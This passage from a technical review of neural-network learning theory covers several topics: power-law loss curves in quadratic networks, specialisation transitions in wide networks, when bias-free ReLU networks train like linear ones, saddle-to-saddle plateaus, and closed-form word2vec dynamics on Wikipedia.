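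The theorem also concerns a modified algorithm, which keeps the weight vectors perpendicular and of length one while learning the target's directions, then fits the strengths of those directions on a small additional sample. Ben Arous and colleagues conjecture that ordinary online training follows the same law. When they simulated ordinary online training with 3,200 input dimensions, 2,400 target directions and β = 1, the loss followed a power law.

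They measured slopes for a related activation, the sum of a linear and a quadratic term, using gradient descent on unlimited data. After an initial drop from the linear term, the slope was −1.08 for β = 1 and −1.38 for β = 3/2, compared with predictions of −1 and −1.33. They chose the fitting range by eye. Both slopes are slightly steeper than predicted. A finite starting strength would cause this, because weak directions would have to grow by a smaller factor to reach half strength, so the network would learn them earlier than T = i^β.

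### One quadratic form for many architectures

*Neural Quadratic Forms* (Ziyin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that similar equations govern early training in many architectures. It considers a layer whose output does not change when its units swap places. A unit can be a neuron with its readout weight, an attention head, or a channel of a convolutional network. The paper also assumes that the output is a smooth function of the weights, and that its derivative with respect to a unit's weights is zero whenever those weights are zero.

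Expand such an output around zero weights. The first-order terms vanish by the last assumption. So do the products between different units, because changing one unit cannot create a gradient for another whose weights are zero. The remaining second-order terms must have the same coefficients for every unit, since the units are interchangeable. With one column of W for all the weights of each unit, this gives

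f(x) = constant + tr[WWᵀB(x)] + higher-order terms.

The matrix B(x) depends on the architecture and the input. For a quadratic network with readout weights of 1, B(x) = xxᵀ and the quadratic form is exact. If the readout weights are trained too, the output is cubic in the weights, so the quadratic form is zero and cannot describe training. A two-layer network with a smooth activation such as tanh, which is roughly linear near zero, reduces to a two-layer linear network. In an attention layer, the weights that decide which inputs receive attention appear only at fourth order, so the layer initially averages over all inputs equally.

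Training then depends only on WWᵀ, as in a quadratic network. If the matrices B(x) share their eigenvectors across all examples, the strength u_k of each feature follows

du_k/dt = u_k(r_k − C_k1u_1 − C_k2u_2 − ⋯).

This is the generalised Lotka–Volterra equation, which ecologists use to model species that compete or cooperate. Here r_k is the correlation of feature k with the labels, up to a constant, and C_kj is its correlation with feature j. When C_kj is positive, learning feature j slows the growth of feature k. If different features are uncorrelated, the equation reduces to the logistic equation, which again gives the plateaus and sudden drops. Ziyin and colleagues recover the solution for linear networks as a special case.

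Their power law is more general than the one for quadratic networks. If the growth rates fall as k^(−a) and the features' contributions to the loss fall as k^(−b), with b > 1, then the gap between the loss and its final value falls as T^(−(b−1)/a). In the quadratic example, the contributions are the squares of the growth rates, so a = β, b = 2β, and (b − 1)/a is again 2 − 1/β.

Ziyin and colleagues tested the approximation on fully connected, convolutional and attention networks, with targets generated by a quadratic form. With starting weights of about 0.01, the approximation followed the original networks almost exactly under three training methods, but with weights of about 0.2 it visibly departed from them. Even with small starting weights, the approximation held for only about the first 100 of 2,000 steps when a tanh network learned from another tanh network, as one would expect once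 the weights grow and the nonlinear terms matter.

### Whether the power law comes from the target

The power law in these models comes from the target. Ben Arous and colleagues assume strengths that fall as a power of i, and Ziyin and colleagues call their power-law spectra "an assumption, not a prediction". The dynamics only convert a list of strengths into a loss curve. At time T, the remaining loss is the sum of s_i² over all directions with s_i below 1/T. A suitable list of strengths can approximate almost any decreasing curve, so a power law in the loss does not by itself support the model.

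An experiment by Ziyin and colleagues illustrates the dependence on structure. They gave each hidden tanh unit one cosine wave as its input, with amplitudes that fell as k^(−θ), and chose a target whose coefficients fell as k^(−1.5). The theory predicts exponents of 1.33, 1 and 0.8 for θ = 0, 0.5 and 1, and the measured slopes were close but slightly steeper. A standard tanh network given the raw input did not follow a power law on the same target.

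Some power laws hold under less specific assumptions. If the strengths fall exponentially, as e^(−i), the network learns direction i at T = e^i, and the remaining loss falls roughly as 1/T², though in visible steps. The 1/t and 1/t³ laws of Martin and colleagues require only a continuous spread of eigenvalues around the cutoff. But these exponents are fixed, so they cannot explain the range of exponents that different targets produce.

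The quadratic model makes one prediction that does not require knowing β. If the loss floor falls with width as m^(−w), then w = 2β − 1, and the time exponent must be 2w/(w + 1). A measured width exponent of 2 would imply a time exponent of 4/3. This relation assumes inputs that vary equally in all directions. In the more general model of Ziyin and colleagues, growth rates and loss contributions can fall at different speeds, and the time exponent then depends on the speed at which growth rates fall, too. Predicting the time exponent for a practical network would therefore require measuring both speeds on its data, which neither Ben Arous and colleagues nor Ziyin and colleagues have done.

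## Networks with general activations and the recovery of target weights

No amount of data is enough to recover the individual weights of a large quadratic network with random Gaussian weights, because its output depends on them only through the matrix S. With most other activations, the output depends on more than S, and recovery becomes possible. Barbier and colleagues calculate when recovery happens for networks of linear width trained on n = αd² examples. With few examples, the best possible learner finds only a quadratic approximation of the target, and its hidden weights have zero overlap with the target's. Above a critical value of α, its hidden units align with the target's. In experiments, standard training methods often stall before reaching this alignment.

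### Splitting the activation into parts

The target network is

f(x) = (1/√m)[a_1 σ(w_1·x/√d) + ⋯ + a_m σ(w_m·x/√d)].

The inputs are independent Gaussians with unit variance, the hidden weights are independent with mean zero and unit variance, and the squared readout weights average 1. The labels contain Gaussian noise of variance Δ. The learner knows all of this, including σ, but not the hidden weights.

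Each sum w_j·x/√d behaves like a standard Gaussian number z, so it is natural to expand σ in Hermite polynomials. These begin with He_1(z) = z, He_2(z) = z² − 1 and He_3(z) = z³ − 3z:

σ(z) = μ_0 + μ_1 He_1(z) + (μ_2/2) He_2(z) + (μ_3/6) He_3(z) + ⋯.

For Gaussian z, different Hermite polynomials are uncorrelated, just as different products of random signs were in the first section. The variance of σ(z) is therefore the sum of μ_ℓ²/ℓ! over ℓ ≥ 1. For a ReLU, the linear part contributes 73% of the variance, the quadratic part 23%, and the higher parts only 3%. For tanh(2z), the linear part contributes 84% and the higher parts 16%. Its quadratic part is zero, as it is for every odd function. The constant μ_0 is easy to learn and can be ignored.

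The network's output splits in the same way. Its linear part depends on the hidden weights only through the vector a_1w_1 + ⋯ + a_mw_m, and its quadratic part only through S = a_1w_1w_1ᵀ + ⋯ + a_mw_mw_mᵀ. The cubic part depends on a similar array with three indices. With d = 200 and m = 100, the vector has 200 independent entries, S has 20,100, and the cubic array has 1,353,400. If the number of examples n is of order d², a learner can determine the vector almost perfectly and S at least in part, but n is far too small to estimate the cubic array entry by entry.

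But all those entries come from the same 20,000 hidden weights, so a learner that finds the weights gets the cubic part and all higher parts at once. Until then, these parts act like extra label noise, with variance 0.011 for a ReLU and 0.103 for tanh(2z) in the normalisation used here.

### Two kinds of overlap

To measure what a learner has found, compare the target with a second network drawn from the posterior, whose hidden weights are w′_1, …, w′_m. The readout weights can be the same in both, because m unknown readout weights matter little beside md unknown hidden weights. On new inputs, the average product of the two outputs is

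K = μ_1²R_1 + (μ_2²/2)R_2 + (μ_3²/6)R_3 + ⋯,

where R_ℓ is 1/m times the sum of a_ia_j(w_i·w′_j/d)^ℓ over all pairs of units i and j. R_1 equals 1, its value when the linear part is fully learned. R_2 measures the agreement between the S matrices of the two networks.

Small overlaps add up differently in the third and higher terms than in the quadratic term. Suppose all readout weights are 1 and no unit matches any other, so that each of the m² overlaps w_i·w′_j/d is typically about 1/√d in size. The sum of their squares, divided by m, is then about m/d = κ, which does not shrink as the network grows. The corresponding sum of cubes is at most about κ/√d, which goes to zero. Many small overlaps can therefore be enough to learn the quadratic part well, but learning the higher parts requires overlaps that stay large.

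Barbier and colleagues assume that a trained unit can align with at most one target unit, and number the units so that partners share an index. Let Q(a) be the average of w_j·w′_j/d over the units with readout weight a. It is 0 if these units have not specialised and 1 if the learner has recovered their weights exactly. The Bayes-optimal error, without the label noise, is then

ε = (μ_2²/2)(R_max − R_2) + the average of a²[g(1) − g(Q(a))],

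with g(q) = μ_3²q³/6 + μ_4²q⁴/24 + ⋯. R_max is the value of R_2 when the learner knows S exactly. The first term is the error in the quadratic part, and the second is the error in everything above it.

### How the calculation works

The posterior probability of a set of overlaps depends on how well networks with those overlaps fit the labels and on how much prior probability those networks have. Both factors grow or shrink exponentially in d², so in a large network almost all of the posterior probability is concentrated at the overlaps that maximize the sum of the two factors' logarithms. Physicists call the maximum of this sum, divided by n, the free entropy.

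It equals the average logarithm of the posterior's normalising constant, which is hard to compute directly. The replica method instead averages the s-th power of that constant. This corresponds to s networks drawn from the same posterior, and the method extrapolates the result to s = 0. The derivation of Barbier and colleagues then has four main steps:

1. They assume that the outputs of these networks and of the target on a new input are jointly Gaussian, so that K determines how well the networks fit. In a test with ReLU units and 300 inputs, a summary of the joint distribution (its moment generating function) differed from the prediction by 1.5% on average.
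2. They express K through R_2 and Q(a), as above.
3. They count the networks with a given Q(a). This reduces to estimating a single weight from a noisy observation, which is a standard calculation.
4. They count the networks with a given R_2, which is harder because R_2 is of fourth order in the weights. They treat S as the unknown instead of the weights, and replace its true distribution with a simpler one that has the same average agreement between networks. The count then follows from the matrix denoising problem that Maillard and colleagues used for quadratic networks.

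If the activation has no quadratic part, the fourth step drops out. Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, treat this case with a different method, which is also not rigorous. They add one hidden unit at a time and ask whether the data can determine its weights. Take the purely cubic activation (z³ − 3z)/√6, for which g(q) = q³, and Gaussian hidden weights. The overlap q of a unit with readout weight a then maximises

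λq³ + q + ln(1 − q), where λ = na²/[md(Δ + ε)].

The first term is the improvement in fit, and the other two are the penalty for restricting the weights to a small region around the target weights. The signal-to-noise ratio λ is the number of examples per hidden weight, multiplied by the squared readout weight and divided by the sum of the label noise and the learner's remaining error.

For small q, the penalty is about q²/2 and the gain is only of order q³, so a slight alignment is always worse than none. The optimal overlap therefore stays at zero until λ reaches about 1.46, where it jumps to about 0.65. Deep linear networks with three or more matrices jump under weight decay for the same reason.

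Because λ depends on ε, one dataset can support two solutions. Suppose all readout weights are equal, there are 1.2 examples per hidden weight, and Δ = 0.01. A learner whose units are unaligned has ε = 1 and λ = 1.19, so they stay unaligned. A learner with an overlap of 0.98 has ε = 0.05 and λ = 20, which is more than enough to sustain that overlap. The second solution has the higher free entropy, so it dominates the posterior. But the first remains a local maximum however many examples there are, and an algorithm that starts there and improves step by step can get stuck.

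### Before and after specialisation

At small α, Q(a) is zero for every unit. Barbier and colleagues call this the universal phase because the error does not depend on whether the hidden weights are Gaussian, binary or from some other distribution with the same mean and variance. Feature learning is weak here, and the learner behaves as it would for a quadratic target with label noise of variance Δ + g(1) instead of Δ.

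A ReLU network improves steadily in this phase as it learns the quadratic part. A tanh network has no quadratic part to learn, so once n is much larger than d, its error stays at 0.103 until the network specialises, then drops suddenly.

Specialisation greatly reduces the error when there is little label noise. For ReLU networks with κ = 0.5, equal readout weights, Δ = 0.0001 and α = 5, the error is 0.0122 without specialisation and 0.000011 with it. The higher parts of the activation contribute 0.0113 of the 0.0122.

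The critical α depends strongly on the readout weights. In the same setting, it is 0.22 if they are all equal, 0.12 if each is +1 or −1, and 0.02 if they are Gaussian. For a network with 200 inputs and 20,000 hidden weights, these values correspond to 8,800, 4,800 and 800 examples. At the critical α, only part of the network may begin to specialise.

The transition also depends on the noise. *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* puts it at α ≈ 5.54 for ReLU units with equal readout weights and Δ = 0.1, which is about 222,000 examples for 200 inputs. The ReLU's higher parts provide the only evidence about individual weights, and this noise hides them because it has nine times their variance. The figure is probably somewhat too high, since Barbier and colleagues later found that this version of their formula tends to predict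 the transition too late.

Units with larger readout weights specialise first. Barbier and colleagues explain that a unit's readout weight acts as a signal-to-noise ratio, because it controls how strongly the labels depend on that unit. They tested networks with 200 inputs and 100 hidden units, with the readout weights split equally among the four values ±3/√5 and ±1/√5. As α increases, the units with weights ±3/√5 specialise first and the others later. The first transition lowers the error much more than the second, as expected, because the units with weights ±3/√5 produce 90% of the output's variance. When all readout weights are equal, almost all units specialise in a single transition. When the readout weights are Gaussian, units specialise in a continuous sequence, and those with readout weights near zero remain unaligned even with a lot of data.

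With enough data, specialisation lets a network beat models with fixed features. Barbier and colleagues compared a specialised network with 150 inputs and 75 hidden units to a random-feature model with 33,750 features, about three times the number of weights in the network. The random-feature model had a higher error, but they had started the network's training close to the target.

Nguyen and Barbier extend the sequence of transitions to readout weights that fall as a power of their rank, i^(−β) with β > 1/2. The number of learnable units grows as (n/d)^(1/(2β)), and the error falls as n^(−(1 − 1/(2β))) until all units are learnable, then as 1/n. Defilippis and colleagues found the same exponent, 1/(2β), for the number of learnable directions of a quadratic target, but there the network learns directions of S rather than the weights of individual units.

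The number of learnable units also indicates how wide the trained network should be. Nguyen and Barbier trained tanh networks with ADAM, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. The target had 200 inputs, 100 hidden units and β = 1. With two examples per target weight, a narrower network predicted better than one as wide as the target, because the extra units fitted noise. Networks whose width was close to the predicted number of learnable units came close to the predicted exponents. In practice, one would have to find this width by trial, since the theoretical value depends on the target's readout weights.

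### The exception for binary weights

A purely quadratic activation has no higher-order parts, so g is zero and aligning individual units does not improve the fit. The units never align when the weights are Gaussian, but *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* predicts that a quadratic network specialises if its hidden weights come from a discrete distribution, such as +1 or −1 with equal probability.

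A binary prior rules out most rotations of the hidden layer and limits the information needed to recover the weights. Each binary weight contains only one bit, whereas the information needed to specify a Gaussian weight grows without bound as the required precision increases. With 150 inputs and 75 hidden units, the binary weights contain 11,250 bits in total. Once a network with binary weights has specialised, its remaining misalignment 1 − Q falls exponentially as α grows.

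Barbier and colleagues tested this case with 150 inputs, 75 units, equal readout weights and Δ = 1.25. They used Metropolis–Hastings sampling, which proposes small random changes to the weights and accepts or rejects them so that the weights eventually follow the posterior. The error of runs that started at the target's weights matched the error predicted for a specialised network.

This transition differs from the threshold for perfect prediction in a quadratic network without label noise, which requires only S. The transition also depends on the learner knowing that the weights are binary.

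### Whether training finds the target's weights

The theory describes what can be learned from the data, but not whether an algorithm will learn it. To test the theory, Barbier and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which samples the posterior for Gaussian weights by moving all the weights together along simulated trajectories guided by the gradient. In networks with 200 inputs, when HMC started at the target's weights, its error followed the prediction for specialised networks with both ReLU and tanh activations. This supports the formulas, but the target's weights are unknown in real problems, so HMC can't start there.

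From random starts, however, HMC quickly reached the error of the universal phase and then stalled, even where the theory predicts that specialised networks dominate the posterior. With more inputs, it stayed on this plateau much longer. This happened for ReLU networks with four readout values at α = 3 and for tanh networks with equal readout weights at α = 2.5. HMC reached the same plateau when the target's weights were binary but the sampler used a Gaussian prior.

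ADAM also stalled, but at a level that depended on the activation. These runs used α = 5, κ = 0.5, equal target readout weights and almost no label noise. ReLU networks stalled at an error of about 0.024, twice their universal-phase error, while tanh networks stalled at about 0.10, equal to their universal-phase error. A single random draw from the unspecialised part of the posterior would give the same factor of two as ReLU, and Maillard and colleagues saw this factor for gradient descent in quadratic networks. Barbier and colleagues suggest that tanh networks avoid this doubling because, before specialising, they behave like a linear model fitted to a noisy linear target. Simple optimisation of such a model can match the Bayesian average.

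They then measured how long each algorithm took to do better than the universal phase as the number of inputs grew. ADAM trained ReLU networks at α = 5, with the best batch size for each number of inputs. HMC sampled networks whose activation combined He_2 and He_3, at α = 1. Both kept the readout weights fixed at the target's values. The table shows how far the measured times deviated from an exponential and from a power law in d, as a χ² statistic for which smaller is better. Each range covers three definitions of success:

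| Readout weights | ADAM, exponential | ADAM, power law | HMC, exponential | HMC, power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 5.6–21.1 | 26.5–61.1 | 1.1–2.2 | 6.4–8.0 |
| +1 or −1 | 4.5–12.7 | 12.0–17.4 | 1.7–2.1 | 7.7–8.6 |
| Gaussian | 0.8–3.0 | 0.6–2.3 | 0.3–0.7 | 0.4–0.6 |

For the two discrete cases, exponential growth fits better at every threshold. For Gaussian readout weights, the tests do not favour either fit. In ADAM runs with uniformly distributed readout weights, exponential growth fits better at two of the three thresholds.

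With equal readout weights, ADAM took a long time to specialise even though it had more than twenty times as many examples as specialisation requires in principle, so a shortage of data cannot explain the delay. The local maximum at zero overlap could explain it, because an algorithm that starts with unaligned units has to cross a region of lower posterior probability. The evidence for exponential time comes from two algorithms and moderate input dimensions, and does not rule out a faster method. When the readout weights were also trained, ADAM eventually reached a lower error but needed at least ten times as many updates to specialise.

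Wider networks remove only part of the gap. Barbier and colleagues trained ReLU networks of different widths on a target with 100 hidden units and 200 inputs, at α = 4. Averaging s independent draws from the unspecialised part of the posterior gives an error of (1 + 1/s) times that of the universal phase. A network with 500 hidden units reached 1.2 times the universal error, the value for s = 5, as if it averaged five separate networks. This is still much higher than the error of a specialised network.

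This seems to conflict with the experiments of Nguyen and Barbier, in which narrower networks did better. Their targets had tanh units and readout weights of very different sizes, so only some units were learnable. In the ReLU experiment, all target units were equally important, and ADAM recovered none of them.

### Networks with two or more hidden layers

For networks with two hidden layers, Barbier and colleagues assume an activation with no quadratic part, such as tanh. The learner can then find the first-layer weights W_1, the second-layer weights W_2, and the product W_2W_1. It can partly learn the product without knowing either factor, much as it can learn S in a network with one hidden layer without knowing the individual weights.

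The first-layer units now differ in importance even if all readout weights are equal. Each unit's influence on the output depends on its effective readout weight, the corresponding entry of W_2ᵀa/√m_2, where a is the vector of readout weights and m_2 is the width of the second layer. These entries vary like Gaussian random variables. First-layer units with large effective readout weights specialise before the others, and the second layer cannot specialise until the first layer has begun to.

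In simulations with 200 inputs, 100 units in each hidden layer and Δ = 0.2, this order was clearest with Gaussian readout weights, and the second layer followed the first gradually. With equal readout weights, the overlaps for the second layer and the product jumped together near α = 2.8. In both cases, HMC runs that started at the target's weights matched the predicted overlaps, including their variation from unit to unit.

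From random starts, HMC found part of this structure. At α = 4 with equal readout weights, it settled into a state in which the first layer had specialised and the second had not, with an error of about 0.2. It moved on towards full specialisation only in a small network with 50 inputs. ADAM did worse. As the number of inputs grew, it stalled at the error of a network in which neither layer had specialised. HMC's partial success does not occur in a network with one hidden layer and equal readout weights, where every unit is equally hard to find.

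For three or more hidden layers, the theory also excludes a linear part, so specialisation is the only way to learn. All layers then specialise at the same α, but later layers have smaller overlaps. Deeper targets also need more examples per layer. The simulations for this case used only 30 to 50 inputs because HMC stayed at its starting point in larger three-layer networks.

### Conditions and open problems

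The theory applies to targets with random weights, and to a learner that has the same architecture and uses the distribution of those weights as its prior. Networks trained in practice do not have independent random weights, and nobody knows the right architecture for a real task exactly. The theory also has no equations for training. Its unspecialised solution predicts where HMC and ADAM stall, but the escape times come only from simulations.

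Most of the results assume independent Gaussian inputs. For activations without a quadratic part, Barbier and colleagues extend them to correlated Gaussian inputs and find that correlations lower the error. For ReLU and other activations with a quadratic part, the problem with correlated inputs is unsolved. They also tested their prediction on MNIST images reduced to 144 pixels. The labels came from a random tanh network, so the inputs were realistic but the task was not. The prediction for Gaussian inputs with the same correlations was accurate except at small α, where a few directions of very large variance probably caused the mismatch.

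Barbier and colleagues conjecture that their formula is exact for networks with one hidden layer and no quadratic part, and they outline a partial proof for a special case. They are less sure about ReLU, because that calculation needs the simplified distribution of S. For purely quadratic networks with Gaussian weights, the formula can give a positive overlap when κ is below about 1, which conflicts with the rigorous result. Barbier and colleagues cannot say whether numerical error or a flaw in the formula causes the conflict.

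Their simpler, earlier formula does give zero overlap for these quadratic networks at every width. However, it predicts the overlaps and errors of ReLU networks less accurately. Treating S in more detail might resolve the conflict, but it leads to matrix integrals that nobody can yet solve.

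## Nonlinear networks that learn as linear networks do

Some networks with nonlinear activations train the same way as linear ones, so the exact solutions for linear networks describe them too. The clearest proof covers two-layer ReLU networks on symmetric data. Experiments on attention layers and word embeddings extend parts of the linear theory to models closer to those used in practice, although in several cases the nonlinearity has little effect.

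### ReLU networks on symmetric data

Practical networks usually add an adjustable constant, called a bias, to each unit's weighted sum before applying the activation function. Theorists often leave biases out. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2024), in *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Effectively Linear Networks?*, examine what this omission does, starting from the identity

ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2.

A two-layer ReLU network without biases is a linear function plus a weighted sum of the terms |w_j·x|, which stay the same when x becomes −x. If the network computes an odd function, one that changes sign with its input, these terms must cancel, and only the linear function remains. Such a network therefore cannot represent the product of three signs, x_1x_2x_3, at any width, although a network with biases can.

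The result about training requires the inputs x and −x to be equally likely and to have opposite labels. Any Gaussian distribution with mean zero meets the first condition.

A ReLU unit receives a gradient only from inputs that make its weighted sum positive, which lie on one side of a plane through the origin. In symmetric data, each such x with label y has a partner −x with label −y on the other side, and both contribute the same product yx to the input-output correlation. The average over either side therefore equals the average over all the data. While the weights are small, each unit gets half the update it would get in a linear network, whichever inputs activate it:

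τ dw_j/dt = ½ a_j c and τ da_j/dt = ½ c·w_j,

where c is the average of yx. These equations turn every hidden weight vector towards c or directly away from it, until w_j is close to a_j r for a single direction r of length one. The output is then

f(x) = ½(P + N)(r·x) + ½(P − N)|r·x|,

where P is the sum of a_j² over units with positive readout weights and N is the same sum over units with negative ones. In a wide network with random starting weights, P and N are nearly equal, so the absolute value cancels and the output is linear. The remaining error is then an odd function of the input, like the labels, and the argument about the two sides continues to hold for the rest of training.

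Zhang and colleagues prove that if P = N and the weights start exactly aligned, the ReLU network learns the same functions as a linear network, but at half the speed and with weights √2 times as large. For a task with one mode of strength 3 that starts at 0.001, the linear network reaches half strength at t = 1.33 and the ReLU network at t = 2.67. A network with leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative numbers by a fraction p instead of replacing them with zero, learns at (1 + p)/2 times the linear network's speed. For whitened inputs, the solution of Braun, Dominé and colleagues then gives the whole learning curve in closed form.

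In simulations with small random starting weights, which are not exactly aligned, the weights of the ReLU and linear networks differed by less than 0.3% after rescaling. The loss did not reach zero because the target was not linear and the network could only find the best linear fit.

This equivalence can be harmful when no linear function separates the classes. In 2021, Lyu and colleagues studied datasets enlarged by adding, for every example x, its negative −x with the opposite label. Adding these examples can prevent a ReLU network without biases from learning a task that it might have learned from the original data.

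### What breaks the match

Without symmetry, the units of a ReLU network no longer receive the same signal. If the data consist of a single example, units whose weighted sum of its inputs is positive learn and the rest never change, whereas every unit of a linear network learns.

Greater depth also breaks the match, even on symmetric data. The function

ReLU(ReLU(x_1) − ReLU(x_2)) − ReLU(ReLU(−x_1) − ReLU(−x_2))

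is odd but not linear: it equals 1 at (1, 0) and 0 at both (0, 1) and (1, 1). A network with two hidden layers and no biases computes it exactly. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a deep network without biases learned a symmetric dataset that no two-layer network without biases can fit. When the target was linear, the first and last layers of a deep ReLU network developed rank-one weights like those of a deep linear network, while the layers between them had rank two. If the weights always reach this form, which is a conjecture, the rest of training follows the equations of a deep linear network with different constants.

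On some asymmetric datasets, a ReLU network learns as several separate linear networks would, although the function it computes as a whole is nonlinear. If all inputs are perpendicular to each other, one group of hidden units learns the examples with positive labels and another learns those with negative labels, each as a linear network would. For a task like the product of two signs, the ReLU network's loss curve overlapped with those of four linear networks, each trained on one of the four data points. This is because a hidden unit that points towards (1, 1), for example, has a weighted sum of zero for (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and a negative one for (−1, −1), so it responds only to (1, 1).

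The role of biases is less clear. They let a network represent functions it otherwise could not, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that they are important for learning nonlinear tasks. Yet *Bias-driven Alignment of Linear and ReLU Networks* found in experiments that adding biases made ReLU networks' training simpler and strongly aligned with that of linear models. Both can be true, because a network that can represent a nonlinear function may still spend much of its training learning a linear one.

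### Plateaus in other architectures

Linear networks that start from small weights pass from one saddle point to the next, with a plateau in the loss at each. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) look for a common cause of such plateaus in many kinds of network. Like Ziyin and colleagues, they consider a layer made of interchangeable units. These units can be hidden neurons, convolutional kernels (small filters applied at every position of an image) or attention heads (which determine how much each element of a sequence draws on the others).

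Their explanation has three parts:

- **Wide networks contain the stopping points of narrow ones.** Take a narrow network at a point of zero gradient and replace one unit, with readout weight 1, by two copies with readout weights 0.3 and 0.7. The output is the same and the gradient is still zero. In the wider network, this point is usually a saddle. Kenji Fukumizu and Shun-ichi Amari found this construction in 2000, and Zhang and colleagues add others for ReLU and linear units.
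- **Paths connect these points.** Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and act as one. The same is true of proportional weights in ReLU networks and of linearly dependent weights in linear networks. A wide network can therefore train for a long time as if it had only a few units.
- **Some weights grow much faster than others.** This keeps training close to such a path, so the network gains one effective unit, or a few, at each step.

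In this account, a function is simple if the architecture can express it with few units. This means low rank for linear networks, few kinks for ReLU networks, and few heads for attention layers.

The cause of the uneven growth differs between architectures. In a linear network, it is the data, because stronger modes grow faster and all units grow together along the strongest one. If the weights start at about 0.001 and the two largest strengths are 3 and 1, the component along the second mode is only about 0.01 when the component along the strongest reaches order 1. With strengths of 3 and 2, it is about 0.1, so the stages are less distinct.

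If a unit's output is quadratic in its own weights and its readout weight is also trained, differences in the starting weights cause the uneven growth. The simplest equation of this kind is dv/dt = v². A unit that starts at v = 0.01 reaches 1 at t = 99, by which time a unit that started at 0.008 has reached only 0.038. Under exponential growth, the second unit would be at 0.8 when the first reached 1. One unit therefore grows while the others stay near zero. The quadratic networks of the earlier sections have fixed readout weights instead. Their hidden weights grow exponentially at first, so the directions separate as in a linear network.

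Zhang and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing two-layer linear networks with linear self-attention, a simplified attention layer whose heads are quadratic in their trained key and query weights. Adding units had little effect on the linear network's plateaus, but adding heads shortened those of the attention layer, because the largest starting weights in a bigger random sample are closer together. When all modes had equal strength, the linear network kept only its initial plateau, while the attention layer still learned in stages. Similar loss curves can therefore have different causes, which varying the width helps to distinguish.

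In another experiment, linear networks started from large weights of low rank. The loss fell exponentially at first, then showed plateaus and sudden drops. If the starting rank matched that of the target, the loss fell exponentially throughout, but the network still ended with the low-rank weights typical of rich training. Braun, Dominé and colleagues found a similar result for large balanced weights.

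The account does not fully cover tanh networks. They are nearly linear at first and also develop rank-one weights early in training, but once the weights have grown, units with proportional weights no longer act as one unit, and the network need not approach the next saddle. Large random starting weights also prevent learning in stages. The analysis of uneven growth is partly heuristic and covers only two-layer networks whose units are linear or quadratic in their weights. For ReLU and deep networks, the evidence for the full sequence of stages comes from simulations.

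### Predicting what a model learns from Wikipedia

The examples so far used artificial data, but word embeddings allow a test on real text. Word2vec, a method published by Tomas Mikolov and colleagues in 2013, represents each word by a vector. Training makes the inner product of two vectors large if the words often occur near each other and small if they do not. Adding and subtracting the vectors can then complete analogies. For example, king − man + woman lies close to queen.

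Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, make two simplifications. They replace the word2vec loss with its expansion around zero weights, up to second order in the inner products. They also weight word pairs so that frequent pairs don't dominate, which imitates several adjustments in the original software. If W has one row per word, the loss becomes a multiple of |WWᵀ − M|² plus a constant, where

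M_ij = 2(P_ij − P_iP_j)/(P_ij + P_iP_j).

P_ij is the probability of finding words i and j together, and P_iP_j is what it would be if the two words occurred independently. M_ij is 0 when the words occur together as often as chance predicts, 1 when they occur together three times as often as that, and −2 when they never occur together.

Gradient flow on this loss is the same as the Oja flow of a quadratic network with unlimited data, except for the speed of training. When its weights start very small, the model therefore learns the eigenvectors of M in order of strength until it has used all the dimensions of its word vectors. The word counts predict which features it learns and when. Unlike the solution for deep linear networks, this one needs no whitened inputs or aligned starting weights. However, the derivation for random starting weights is not fully rigorous, and the method does not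 apply to arbitrary weightings of word pairs.

Karkada and colleagues trained both word2vec and the simplified model on 2 billion words of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and vectors of 200 dimensions. The predicted growth of each component closely matched its growth in the simplified model, including the timing, even though training used small random batches and starting weights that were not tiny. Word2vec itself showed a similar sequence of steps.

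The features also matched in content. In both models, the words closest to the first component were personal names such as Jones and David, as in biographies. The words closest to the second component concerned government, and those closest to the third concerned geography. A military component was eleventh in word2vec and tenth in the simplified model. By the hundredth component, there was no obvious theme in either model.

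The next table compares test scores. The methods in the last three rows compute the vectors directly from word counts, without training. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of P_ij/(P_iP_j), apart from the pair weights. Word2vec would learn it with enough dimensions. Positive PMI replaces the negative values with zero. The MEN and WordSim353 scores measure agreement with human ratings of how related two words are.

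| Method | Analogies | MEN | WordSim353 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec | 68.0% | 0.744 | 0.698 |
| Simplified model | 65.1% | 0.755 | 0.682 |
| Factorising M | 66.3% | 0.755 | 0.683 |
| Factorising positive PMI | 50.6% | 0.740 | 0.690 |
| Factorising PMI | 8.4% | 0.448 | 0.221 |

PMI does badly because it goes to minus infinity for pairs that never occur together, so these pairs dominate a least-squares fit. The analogy test is stronger evidence for M than the other two tests, on which positive PMI does about as well.

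Karkada and colleagues also examine how the model learns to complete analogies. The difference between the vectors of two related words, such as a verb's past tense and its participle, lies mostly along a few of the leading eigenvectors. For verb tenses, many of these eigenvectors concern history or change over time. The first components the model learns capture more of what such word pairs have in common, while later ones add mostly noise. The highest signal-to-noise ratio roughly predicts how well the model completes each type of analogy.

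The order of learning depends on the loss as well as the text. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) studies a simplified next-word prediction model in which concepts also emerge as principal components of text statistics. The model learns these concepts at different times with an ordinary squared loss, but all at once with a suitably weighted one.

### The case for solving linear models first

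Results like these support using solvable networks to understand nonlinear ones. Simon and colleagues compare deep linear networks to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, simple systems that physicists could solve exactly and that gave them intuition for complicated ones. They see greedy, low-rank learning as the consistent lesson of linear networks, and note that nonlinear networks often behave similarly, learning simpler functions first. They add that any complete theory of deep learning will have to include the solvable cases.

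Nam and colleagues recommend studying layered linear models first. They argue that a phenomenon that appears in such a model may need no explanation in terms of nonlinearity or complicated data. One of their examples is neural collapse, the tendency of an image classifier's last hidden layer to represent all images of a class almost identically. The layer's activity then occupies no more dimensions than there are classes. In a linear network with balanced layers, the hidden features have the same rank as the readout weights, so they too occupy no more dimensions than there are classes.

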